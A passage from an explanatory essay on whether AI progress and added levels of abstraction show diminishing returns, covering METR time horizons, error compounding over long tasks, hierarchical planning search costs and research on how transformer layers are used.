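A single number also leaves out differences in models' strengths. On a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images. Still, Ho and colleagues' predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, so the index is good evidence that some models are better than others across the board. But the line that Epoch AI reports for the best models since late 2024 is straight partly because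 of the assumed curve.

### Time horizons

Capability can also be measured in hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced a measure called the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers paid skilled professionals to do software and research tasks and recorded how long the successful attempts took. Picking out a certain kind of file took 3 seconds, for example, and speeding up a program for testing financial trades took 8 hours. Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times. For each agent, the researchers fitted a logistic curve of its success rate against the time the task took humans. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its predicted success rate is 50%.

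A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents usually finish much faster, so it doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, so adding separate jobs doesn't make a task longer.

Time horizons depend heavily on the required success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) includes a formula for converting to other rates. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter than the 50% horizon, the formula makes the 99% horizon about 200 times shorter, so a 50% horizon of two hours would correspond to a 99% horizon of about 35 seconds. That figure is an extrapolation, and METR (2026) warns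 that measuring 99% horizons would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in every range of lengths.

The horizon doesn't necessarily measure ability on a ratio scale, even though hours are a ratio scale. Lewis compares Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes, to Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would have added more capability than all previous AI research. Lewis suggests that the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them. If so, the exponential curve would come from human task times, and AI ability could be rising at a roughly constant rate.

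Putting the horizon on a logarithmic scale makes the steps more sensible but not equal. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

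Time horizons and the capability index may largely measure the same progress on different scales. Ho and colleagues found that the horizon roughly doubled with each extra 0.19 units on their original scale. A straight line on that scale is therefore an exponential in hours, and we can't tell from the data which one shows the true shape of progress. The shape can be hard to determine even when researchers agree on a scale. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four kinds of growth curve to METR's results. All four fitted the existing data equally well but gave different forecasts.

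A horizon can also become infinite if an agent's success rate levels off above 50% as tasks get longer. Ord argues that such a system could do the benchmark's kinds of tasks reliably at any length, but might still be unable to keep learning, learn from few examples or be creative. METR sees a good argument that AGI would have an infinite horizon. But an infinite horizon wouldn't imply AGI, because the tasks cover only part of what people can do. In METR's follow-up work, horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

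In practice, very long horizons mostly reflect the limits of the measurement. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A forum discussion, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, concerns an alternative method that defines the horizon as the task length at which an AI's success curve crosses that of humans. This method gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of more than 800,000 years, but only 35.9 minutes on the assumption that better-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks.

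### When small gains in accuracy add up

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. Suppose that a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, that its errors are independent of one another, and that any error ruins the whole task. Its chance of completing n steps is p multiplied by itself n times. The number of steps it can complete with success rate s is then

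number of steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

With a success rate of 50%, this gives:

| Accuracy per step | Steps |
|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Accuracy rises by 0.9 percentage points and then by only 0.09, but the length of the task grows tenfold each time. The task length, in steps, is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so it is proportional to the time between failures.

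Whether this means steady returns depends on how much effort it takes to remove errors. If the same effort always cuts the error rate to a tenth, task length grows exponentially with effort. If each cut takes ten times as much effort as the last, task length grows roughly in proportion to effort. If each takes a hundred times as much, returns diminish on this scale too. The formula alone doesn't show which of these is true.

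To test models on long tasks directly, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list that paired five-letter words with whole numbers. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and told the models to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step.

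Larger models lasted for many more turns, and Sinha and colleagues saw no sign of diminishing returns to size. But they tested at most four sizes from each family, which is weak evidence about the shape of the curve. Even the best model, the largest Qwen3, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. With 99% accuracy on every step and independent errors, it would have lasted about 69 turns.

The models became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors they put in, the worse the models did on turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long record without errors almost perfectly, but they too got worse when it contained mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong.

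Reasoning also helped models do more steps in a single turn. Without it, even very large models couldn't reliably add more than six numbers at once. Among 2025 reasoning models, GPT-5 could do 2,176 steps with at least 80% success, and Claude 4 Sonnet could do 432. If errors were independent, those lengths would imply accuracies per step of about 99.99% and 99.95%, a difference that most short tests would miss. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that success at this kind of addition is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

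When errors are not independent, a model can also handle longer tasks than the formula predicts. For example, a model that is always right on half of its tasks and has 98% accuracy per step on the other half has an average accuracy of 99%. Its success rate never falls to 50%, so its 50% horizon is infinite, even though it fails almost half of all very long tasks. Correcting mistakes also lengthens the horizon. If a model with 99% accuracy per step caught nine out of ten errors in time, its 50% horizon would be 693 steps instead of 69.

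METR's results show something like this clustering. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI system attempted the same task several times, the results were all successes or all failures in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. The gap between horizons also suggests clustering. If errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, the 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found a ratio of four to six. So average accuracy on short steps doesn't reliably predict how long a task a model can finish.

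### Questions that need no special scale

We can avoid some of these difficulties by choosing a fixed result and measuring the money, time or computation needed to reach it. These quantities already have units, and we only need to recognise the result when a system achieves it. Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of capability has been falling about sixfold a year, although their range runs from no fall to a fiftyfold fall. Their estimate still depends partly on their scale, because they assume that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Training old and new designs to the same score and comparing the compute used would be more direct.

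Costs are an incomplete measure of the shape of progress, though. If the tenth milestone costs twice as much as the ninth, returns may have diminished, or somebody may have chosen a much harder milestone. Lewis thinks economic indicators are the least bad summary of AI progress, since it is much easier to see why a doubling of unemployment would matter than why a score of 300 on a capability index would.

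Experimenters can also remove a level and see whether the outcome changes. In the block-pushing experiment from the first section, adding a second level of planning raised success on long tasks from 17% to 61%. That is an improvement on any scale that ranks more success above less, but whether it is larger than a further improvement can depend on the scale. Suppose a third level had raised success to 85%. It would have added fewer percentage points than the second level did (24, compared with 44), but it would have raised the odds of success by more (about 4.1, compared with 1.4).

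We could instead measure how much computation each version needs to reach the same success rate. We would still have to say whether we mean the amount saved or the proportion. If a second level cuts the computation from 100 hours to 50, and a third cuts it from 50 to 25, the third saves half as many hours as the second but the same percentage.

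## Why might each added level of a hierarchy save less work than the last?

In planning, we can calculate how much searching each level of a hierarchy saves. Suppose a planner needs 64 actions to reach its goal and has three options at every step. If it knows nothing else, it may have to try all 3^64 possible sequences, or about 3.4 × 10^30. In general, finding a plan of n steps with b options at each step can mean trying up to about b^n sequences.

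Suppose the planner first makes a rough plan with eight stages, each requiring eight actions. With three options per step again, it considers 3^8, or 6,561, sequences for the rough plan and the same number for each stage, for a total of 59,049. These short searches take far less work than one search over all 64 actions because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

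Splitting a plan into stages works best when the stages are about equally long. If one stage took 57 actions and the other seven took one each, with three choices per action, the long stage alone would have about 1.6 × 10^27 possible sequences to search. Bergmann and Wilke, in *Building and Refining Abstract Planning Cases by Change of Representation Language*, estimate the amount of search as roughly the number of choices per action raised to the power of the longest stage's length. They take this analysis from Richard Korf, who showed in *Planning as Search* (1987) that levels of abstraction, which are versions of the problem with some of the detail left out, can at best reduce the search from exponential in the length of the plan to linear.

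Getting all the way down to linear takes many levels. Montgomery and Durfee (1993), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving*, derive the result by assuming that each step at one level expands into k steps at the level below. A plan of n steps then breaks into (n − 1)/(k − 1) small problems, which cost b^k each. For the 64-step plan, this gives:

| Levels, including the most detailed | Steps per small problem | Small problems | Total cost |
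|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | about 3.4 × 10^30 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 59,049 |
| 3 | 4 | 21 | 1,701 |
| 6 | 2 | 63 | 567 |

Adding a second level divides the work by about 6 × 10^25, adding a third divides it by 35, and the next three together divide it by only 3. Korf's result is "linear" because the work grows in proportion to the length of the plan, provided that builders add levels as plans get longer, and not because each level saves the same amount.

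### Finding one item in a million

An even simpler model shows where the savings run out. Imagine looking for one file among n files, sorted into folders within folders. If there are k levels and every folder has the same number of entries, each folder lists n^(1/k) of them. The searcher reads one list per level, so the cost is

cost = k × n^(1/k)

With a million files, the costs are:

| Levels | Entries per list | Total cost |
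|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 |
| 4 | 31.6 | 126 |
| 5 | 15.8 | 79 |
| 6 | 10 | 60 |
| 14 | 2.7 | 38 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 40 |

The second level saves 998,000 look-ups, the third saves 1,700 and the fourth about 174. Returns also diminish in proportional terms, since the second level cuts the number of look-ups 500-fold, the third less than sevenfold and the sixth by only about a quarter. Eventually an added level increases the number of look-ups, and 40 look-ups are worse than 38 on any scale that keeps the ranking.

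The best number of levels, k, is the one that minimizes the number of entries read, k·n^(1/k), where n is the number of files. The logarithm of that number is ln k + (ln n)/k. Its slope is 1/k − (ln n)/k², which is zero when k = ln n. For a million files, ln n is about 13.8, so 14 levels are best. Each list then has about 2.7 entries (the number e), however many files there are. Beyond that point, an extra level adds more entries to read than it removes by shortening the other lists.

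The best number of levels rises with the size of the collection, from 7 for a thousand files to 14 for a million and 28 for a trillion. If every list has ten entries, each further level adds ten look-ups and multiplies the number of files the system can handle by ten. A builder can therefore get the same return from every level if the problems keep growing, but gets less and less from each level if the problem stays the same size.

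*Mathematics for and by Human Cognition* (Aenugu, 2026) derives the same arithmetic from the limits of human memory. If people can search among only C concepts at a time, they can handle N concepts by grouping them into about log_C N levels, and the work of searching is then C × log_C N. Psychologists have estimated that working memory holds around four or seven items. For a million concepts, a capacity of four gives ten levels and about 40 units of work, and a capacity of seven gives about 50 units. Both are close to the minimum of 38. Aenugu argues that this limit has pushed mathematicians towards compact, reusable ideas, and that AI systems with the computing power for long searches may have less reason to invent them.

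That conclusion assumes the searcher has to read entries one by one. A searcher who could take in a thousand entries at a glance would find any of a million files in a two-level hierarchy in two glances, and a third level would only add another glance. Improving the searcher's ability to take in entries therefore makes added levels less useful.

The model also leaves out the effort of moving between levels. If opening each list took as much effort as reading ten entries, the best number of levels would fall from 14 to 6, and if it took as much as reading a hundred, it would fall to 4.

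Above all, the model assumes perfect abstractions, with labels that always lead to the right folder. If the searcher chose correctly 95% of the time at each level and could never go back, the search would succeed 86% of the time with three levels and 49% with fourteen. This comparison slightly overstates the deeper hierarchy's disadvantage, because choosing correctly is probably easier among three folders than among a hundred. But the risk of a wrong choice still adds up over many levels, so experiments with real agents might find fewer useful levels than the formula suggests.

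### When the rough plan is wrong

The savings in planning depend on assumptions like these. In *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving*, Knoblock (1991) identified conditions that guarantee the fall from exponential to linear search. The number of levels has to grow with the length of the plan, and the parts have to be equally long. The final plan can't be much longer than the shortest one, and the planner must never have to abandon a rough plan because a later part turns out to be impossible.

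The Tower of Hanoi puzzle meets all of these conditions. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Ignoring the disks one by one, starting with the smallest, gives a series of easier and easier puzzles. When Montgomery and Durfee tested planners on the puzzle, planning time with abstraction grew in proportion to the length of the solution, as the theory predicts.

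Montgomery and Durfee also had many agents work on the parts of a plan at once, so planning time grew only with the logarithm of the plan's length. With two steps per part, each added level doubles the length of plan the agents can handle and adds one more round of work. The return on time stays steady, but the number of agents also doubles, and most of them wait for the levels above to finish. By Montgomery and Durfee's formula, the average agent is busy 58% of the time with three levels and 33% with six.

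Even where the conditions hold, the first added level saves so much partly because the planner it is compared with is so inefficient. In *Abstracting the Tower of Hanoi* (Knoblock, 1990), abstraction brought an exponential saving for a planner that would otherwise have searched every possibility. It helped less when the planner followed one line of moves until it got stuck, because that planner would have skipped most of the possibilities anyway. Few practical planners search everything, so real returns probably start much lower than 10^25 and fall less steeply.

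An added level can also save nothing if nobody finds the right way to describe the problem at that level. Bergmann and Wilke give the example of a planner that has to raise a counter from 0 to 8, one unit at a time. Planners of that period usually made a problem more abstract by deleting facts from its description, but the counter's value is the only fact, so deleting it removes the whole problem. Grouping the values into "low", "medium" and "high" instead splits the eight steps into two sets of four, which cuts the search from b^8 to about b^4.

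Making the rough plan takes work too. Some planners solve an easier version of a problem to estimate how far they are from the goal, then use an even easier version to help solve the first easier one. Hansson, Mayer and Valtorta (2018) show that searching such a hierarchy doesn't by itself reduce the computation.

In *The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving* (Bacchus and Yang, 1992), the benefit of abstraction depends on the probability that the planner can fill in a rough plan at the next level down. Abstraction saves a lot of work when this probability is very high, because the planner rarely has to start again. It also saves a lot when the probability is very low, because bad plans tend to fail before the planner has done much work on them. In between, the planner can carry a bad plan down through several levels before discovering the problem, and abstraction may not help at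 all. Bacchus and Yang's *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving* reports experiments in which hierarchies sometimes made planning slower.

Deeper hierarchies can lead to much longer plans even if every rough plan is workable. *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 1995) compares two hierarchies on a family of problems with n facts to set. Both hierarchies give each fact its own level, and they differ only in the order of neighbouring levels. With the good order, every two further levels add two steps to the plan. With the bad order, the planner keeps undoing and redoing its earlier work, so every two further levels more than double the plan's length. At 20 levels, the good order gives a plan of 20 steps and the bad order gives one of 2,046.

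A planner without any hierarchy can solve these problems quickly if it follows the simple rule of reusing actions already in the plan before adding new ones. Two well-known programs for building hierarchies automatically can't distinguish the good order from the bad one, and Bäckström and Jonsson prove that choosing the best order is computationally hard in general. They designed the problems to show how badly a hierarchy can perform, so the problems are little evidence about the typical case. But they do show that an unnecessary level can do more harm than wasting a little time.

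### The cost of checking each level

So far, the planner has used every level for every problem. In a system that handles many different requests, some levels will be useful for only some of them. *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (Konidaris, 2015) describes an agent that learns a set of skills, builds a simpler description of the world that contains only what those skills require, then learns broader skills within that description. Each round adds a level to both the skills and the description.

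Konidaris tested the idea on a simulated taxi that carries a passenger around a 5-by-5 grid with four depots. At the bottom level, where the taxi moves one square at a time, there are 650 possible situations. Skills such as "drive to the blue depot" reduce this to 20, and higher-level skills such as "take the passenger to the red depot" reduce it to 4. To answer a request, the planner starts at the top and moves down until it reaches a level that can describe both the starting point and the goal.

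| Request | Situations at the level used | Time with hierarchy | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the passenger to another depot | 4 | under 1 ms | 1,423 ms |
| The same start, with the taxi's final depot also specified | 20 | 11 ms | 1,767 ms |
| Leave the passenger at an ordinary square | 650 | 1,343 ms | 1,315 ms |

The middle level saves more than 1.7 seconds on the second request. If the middle level would have taken about as long on the first request, the top level saves only about 10 milliseconds more there. On the third request, neither level helps, and the planner wastes 12 milliseconds trying them.

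Konidaris concludes that deeper hierarchies are not necessarily better, because each level adds the work of checking whether it fits the request and possibly of planning there without success. To be worthwhile, a level must have far fewer situations than the one below it and handle many of the requests.

In the taxi example, the checking takes very little work compared with the work saved. A further level would save little, mainly because only four situations are left to simplify. The test also favoured the hierarchy, because Konidaris designed the skills by hand for an agent that mostly expects trips between depots. If most passengers wanted to go to ordinary squares, both upper levels would usually be useless.

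### Which difficulties can abstraction remove?

In his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*, Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, gave a different reason to expect diminishing returns. He divided the difficulty of making software into two kinds. Essential difficulty is deciding exactly what the software should do and getting its many concepts to fit together. Accidental difficulty comes from the tools, for example from having to express those concepts in instructions a particular machine can run.

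High-level programming languages are levels of abstraction that removed a great deal of accidental difficulty, such as having to keep track of where the machine stored each number. Brooks reports that most observers credited these languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. But he argues that a language can at most provide all the concepts the programmer already has in mind. As languages approach that limit, each new one has less accidental difficulty left to remove.

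Suppose a project takes 100 days, 60 of them spent on accidental difficulties, and each new level of tools halves the remaining accidental work. The first level cuts the project to 70 days, the second to 55 and the third to 47.5, but no number of levels can cut it below 40. Better tools alone could make programmers ten times as productive only if accidental work took up at least nine-tenths of their time, and Brooks doubted that it still did.

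Brooks's argument assumes that each level leaves the essential work to somebody else. That is true of a programming language, but Cursor's planners decide how to divide up a browser, which is design work and so essential in Brooks's sense. Brooks also thought that people could reduce the essential work by buying existing software instead of writing their own. His argument is therefore a good reason to expect diminishing returns from levels that only translate instructions, but a much weaker one for levels that make decisions.

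It can also be hard to tell in advance which difficulties are essential. Astronomers once spent a lot of time multiplying large numbers, which might have looked like an unavoidable part of their work until John Napier published his logarithms in 1614 and turned multiplication into addition. Aenugu, who discusses this case, suggests looking for a new abstraction when finding it and then using it to solve the problem is expected to take less work than continuing without it. An abstraction that saves barely more work on one problem than it took to find may still be very valuable if people can reuse it on thousands of others. Models of a single search, like the one with a million files, leave out that benefit.

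### Can the level below set a limit?

Even a well-designed level is limited by what the level below allows. Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, formalises this as a theorem called the Law of the Stack. Bennett defines "intelligence" by how few examples and how little energy a system needs to adapt, rather than by how well it performs. Most AI systems adapt only in software, on fixed hardware, while in living things the cells, the organs and the whole organism all adapt.

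In Bennett's framework, a system's policy at each level is a constraint on what it does. The policy's "weakness" is the number of more specific behaviours that it still allows, so a weaker policy leaves more options open. Those options supply the vocabulary of the next level up. If the lower policy leaves m options open, the next level has at most m terms. Any statement at that level is a selection from those terms, so there can be at most 2^m statements. This gives the theorem:

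utility of the upper level + number of correct outputs ≤ 2^m

Here "utility" is the difference in weakness between the weakest and the strictest policies that still perform the upper level's task correctly. It measures how much room the upper level has to adapt. The left-hand side can be at most 8 if the lower level leaves 3 options open, and at most 1,024 if it leaves 10.

An earlier paper, *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023), calls an abstraction layer "a bottleneck on intelligence". If the layer is fixed, a system can do no better than choose the weakest policy that gets the task right. Any further improvement has to come from changing the layer itself. For example, a programmer who has improved a program as much as possible in Python might get further gains by rewriting it in C, a lower-level language. Engineers can even rearrange the circuits of some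 chips after manufacture.

The theorem is sound, but the limit is usually so high that it may not matter. With only 300 options at the lower level, 2^m is about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The theorem also shows only that a limit exists for any fixed lower level, not that returns diminish on the way to it. The limit can even rise from one level to the next, since the options left open at one level determine the limit for the level above.

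Bennett also infers that making the upper level more adaptable requires a weaker policy below. That follows if the upper level has already reached the limit. Otherwise, a different lower policy that leaves just as many options open might be enough, if those options are more useful. In arguing for weak policies, Bennett assumes that all possible tasks are equally likely. When designers know which tasks to expect, as Konidaris did with the taxi, they may do better with a level that rules out most possibilities and makes the common tasks easy.

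A weaker version of the claim seems right for AI agents. Managers can divide up a language model's work and check its results, but if the model can't do a necessary step, and nobody can break that step into easier ones, more managers won't help. Somebody has to improve the model or give it a new tool.

Leaving more options open at the lower level has a drawback, though. Bennett notes in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) that a larger vocabulary slows learning and inference because there is more to search through. Higher levels therefore face two opposing pressures, to keep the vocabulary small and to allow policies that are as weak as possible. A builder who leaves more options open at the lower level to raise the limit on what higher levels can achieve may need a better search method before the system can use those options.

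## Do the later layers of a neural network add as much as the earlier ones?

Konidaris's taxi agent built its levels one at a time, so it was easy to see what each one saved. A neural network learns all its layers together during training, and nobody decides in advance what each layer is for. Each unit gives some of its inputs more weight than others. In an image network, a unit that combines a horizontal edge with a vertical one can respond to corners, and a unit in the next layer that combines four corners can respond to windows. If every layer builds on the last in this way, later layers can do things that earlier ones can't.

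In theory, adding layers can give an enormous advantage. Two simple units can compute a function whose graph is a single peak, rising from 0 to 1 and falling back to 0. If a second pair of units applies the same function to the result, the graph has two peaks, and a third pair makes four. Each added layer uses two units and doubles the number of peaks, so 20 layers, with 40 units in total, produce a zigzag with more than a million straight segments. A network with only one layer of such units would need more than a million of them to draw the same zigzag, because each unit adds at most one bend.

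Matus Telgarsky used zigzags like this to prove a theorem in 2016. For any whole number k, there are functions that a network with about k³ layers can compute with only a few units in each layer. A network with about k layers can't approximate them unless its number of units grows exponentially with k.

Returns to depth don't diminish in the zigzag example, since the twentieth layer doubles the number of peaks just as the second did. But the theorem shows only that such functions exist. Predicting text may not require such a function, and even if it does, training may not find the efficient deep solution.

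### How a transformer uses its layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. It works as a running total:

new total = old total + the layer's output

Part of each layer brings in information from earlier tokens, and the rest processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token.

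Adding outputs together makes deep networks much easier to train but makes it harder for late layers to have much effect. Suppose every layer adds an update of length 1 in a random direction. The total will be about 2 units long after four layers and about 10 after a hundred. The fifth update is half as long as the total it joins, and the 101st is only a tenth as long. Late layers could compensate by learning larger weights, but most training methods penalise large weights.

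In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) investigated what the late layers do. They studied the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 model families, and most of their main results come from Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They concentrated on maths because removing layers harms maths performance most. In earlier work they cite, Andrey Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers with little effect on a general-knowledge test, but the same didn't hold for maths.

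In Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each update relative to the running total stayed fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, and stayed low until the last few layers. At about the same point, the layers switched from mostly cancelling parts of the running total to mostly reinforcing what was already there. With random updates of equal size, the relative size would have declined gradually as the total grew, so the total's growth can't fully explain the sudden drop.

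To find out which layers depended on which, Csordás and colleagues ran each problem twice. On the second run they skipped one layer, passing the running total on unchanged, and measured how much the later layers' updates changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed them a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. Yet skipping a late layer affected the predicted tokens about as much as skipping an early one. The late layers were therefore important to the prediction, but worked mostly independently of one another.

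The researchers then skipped a layer only for tokens up to a certain point in the text and measured the effect on the tokens after it. This time, skipping layers in the second half had little effect, except for a few at the very top. If late layers computed intermediate results that the model needed later in the problem, skipping them should have done more damage.

Another method, the logit lens, converts the running total into a prediction at every layer, as if the network ended there. From around the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, these predictions moved steadily closer to the final one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network mostly refines the prediction of the current token.

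### Do harder questions use more layers?

To name the capital of the country where an author was born, a model must first identify the country. If a model worked through such steps in successive layers, it should rely more on the later layers for questions with more steps. Csordás and colleagues tested this on questions with a known number of steps and on maths problems of graded difficulty, using 20 examples of each kind. The average position of the influential layers didn't rise with either the number of steps or the difficulty. The researchers don't know how the models solve the longer or harder problems without relying more on the later layers.

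They also compared the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B with the 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B. For each pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map (a fixed set of weights) to predict the larger model's running total from the smaller model's. Layers at the same relative position matched best, such as those halfway through each model. This suggests that the larger model spreads the same work over more layers. If it used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, those layers should have been hard to predict. But even the best match can be poor, and the part that the maps failed to predict could include something new.

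Most of these tests used only ten maths problems, which is probably enough to show a sharp change in the middle of a network but could easily miss a deep computation that models rarely need. The maps come from a single pair of models. Qwen 3 32B also didn't fit the pattern. Its early layers seemed to work separately until around layer 40, and later layers then used all of their results.

There is also good evidence that extra layers improve models overall, even if they do so through small adjustments. Across 132 models on a public leaderboard, Csordás and colleagues found that deeper models did better even after they controlled for width, the number of units per layer.

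Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied similar tests to Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. Effective depth is the part of a network's depth that does new work for later steps to build on. Hu and colleagues estimated it in three ways:

- the layer where updates switch from cancelling the running total to reinforcing it
- the layer where the gap between the provisional and final predictions falls below half its maximum
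- the layer where the top five provisional tokens first overlap with the final top five by more than 30%

On grade-school maths, the versions that follow instructions gave these shares of total depth:

| Model | Layers | Switch to reinforcing | Gap halved | Top five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| 7B | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| 14B | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| 32B | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

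The share of effective layers changes little with model size, which Hu and colleagues take as evidence that larger models don't use their depth any better. But if 70% of layers are effective at any depth, doubling the depth also doubles the number of effective layers. A stable share therefore can't explain diminishing returns unless each effective layer also contributes less.

The three measures also give different estimates of how much of the network is left for refinement. In the largest model, the share is about a quarter by the first measure and about a twentieth by the third. By the second measure, one small model had an effective depth of 7% on grade-school maths and 89% on contest problems, which looks more like a failure of the measure than a fact about the model. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their two measures based on provisional predictions are unstable.

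The 32B model did not use much more of its depth on harder tasks. By the first measure, it used 69% for everyday language questions, 73% for grade-school maths and 69% for contest maths. Training for long written reasoning didn't increase the share either, even though it makes models much better at complex problems. Hu and colleagues suggest that these models reason better because they can write more tokens, rather than because they do deeper computation for each one.

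Writing lets a model get around the limit on its depth. A 48-layer model can perform at most 48 layers of computation in sequence before it produces a token. But it can then read that token and start again from the first layer, so 100 tokens of written reasoning allow a chain of up to 4,800 layers. In the addition tests by Sinha and colleagues, described earlier, even very large models managed only about six numbers without written reasoning, while GPT-5 managed more than 2,000 with it. This suggests that a network with dozens of layers can't carry out dozens of dependent steps of this kind without writing anything down. It doesn't show that a large model has only six useful layers, because one addition may need several layers and a model can do some additions in parallel.

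### Guessing first and refining later

Easy and hard tokens seem to need different amounts of depth. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) tracked the provisional predictions of four models with a more accurate version of the logit lens. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time in the last layer. Later layers changed around 80% of those early predictions.

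Words such as "the" became the top-ranked prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until nearly layer 20. When the answer to a factual question was three tokens long, Pythia-6.9B needed about 27 layers for the first token, 20 for the second and 12 for the third. This makes sense, because "City" is easy to predict after "New York".

This need not contradict the finding that harder problems don't use more layers, because Gupta and colleagues measured how long a prediction took to emerge, while Csordás and colleagues measured how much later layers depended on earlier ones. A difficult word might need more rounds of adjustment without needing a longer chain of reasoning.

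For multiple-choice questions, the first half of the network mostly picked out the permitted answers and the second half chose between them. To test this, Gupta and colleagues copied a model's internal state while it judged whether a text was positive or negative, then inserted that state while the model was answering a question with options A to D. The model still answered with one of the letters when they inserted it in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it in a late one. So refinement can include choosing the answer, which determines whether the model gets the question right.

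### Why extra layers might help less and less

The usual measure of how well a language model predicts text is its loss, a penalty that is larger when the model gives the real next token a lower probability. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, tried to separate the effect of depth on loss from the effects of width and training data. Using about 200 results from an earlier family of models, they fitted this formula:

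loss = a/width^0.98 + b/depth^1.2 + c/data^0.30 + a fixed minimum

The part of the loss that depends on depth falls roughly in proportion to 1/depth, though the exponent is uncertain by about 0.3 either way. Suppose that part is 0.10 in a 10-layer network. It would fall to about 0.05 with 20 layers and 0.025 with 40, so the first ten added layers reduce the loss by 0.05 and the next twenty by only half as much.

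Adding more layers to the 10-layer network can lower the loss by at most 0.10 in total, however many we add. Whether returns diminish also depends on the scale, because 1 divided by the part of the loss that more layers can remove rises in a straight line with depth. But that scale ignores the rest of the loss, so it would be a strange way to measure the quality of the whole model.

Liu and colleagues think the layers work like a crowd whose guesses we average. If many people guess the number of beans in a jar, and their errors are independent, the error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of people. A loss that depends on the square of the error then shrinks in proportion to 1 divided by the number of people. Fifty similar layers could improve a prediction in the same way without any of them building on the others.

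The models' behaviour fits this explanation quite well. In the small model Pythia-410m, 99.6% of tokens received small updates of similar size throughout the middle layers. The average update also got smaller in deeper models, roughly in proportion to 1/depth. Liu and colleagues would expect easy tokens to stop changing early if each layer worked at a new level of abstraction. Only 0.4% of tokens did, and the ones they checked were the first tokens of documents.

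They also trained small networks to imitate a 128-layer one. When the larger network's layers were all different and random, the error due to depth fell roughly in proportion to 1/depth. When its layers were all identical, the error could fall in proportion to 1/depth³, so doubling the depth could cut it to an eighth. Networks of the same design therefore gained different amounts from added depth, depending on what they had to learn.

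A language model must do more than averaging. To test how Pythia-12b completes "The Space Needle is in downtown", Liu and colleagues corrupted the words "The Space Needle" and then restored the model's internal state at one point at a time. They found two groups of layers that mattered. The first retrieved information about the Space Needle, and the second used it to produce "Seattle". A network might therefore contain a few levels of abstraction, each spread over many similar layers. If adding layers mostly enlarges these groups, the network becomes more accurate without gaining a new level.

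Liu and colleagues chose their formula partly because it fitted the data, and they can't rule out that another mechanism produces the same pattern. Still, their account explains why deeper models are better even though many layers seem redundant.

### Is the problem depth or the running total?

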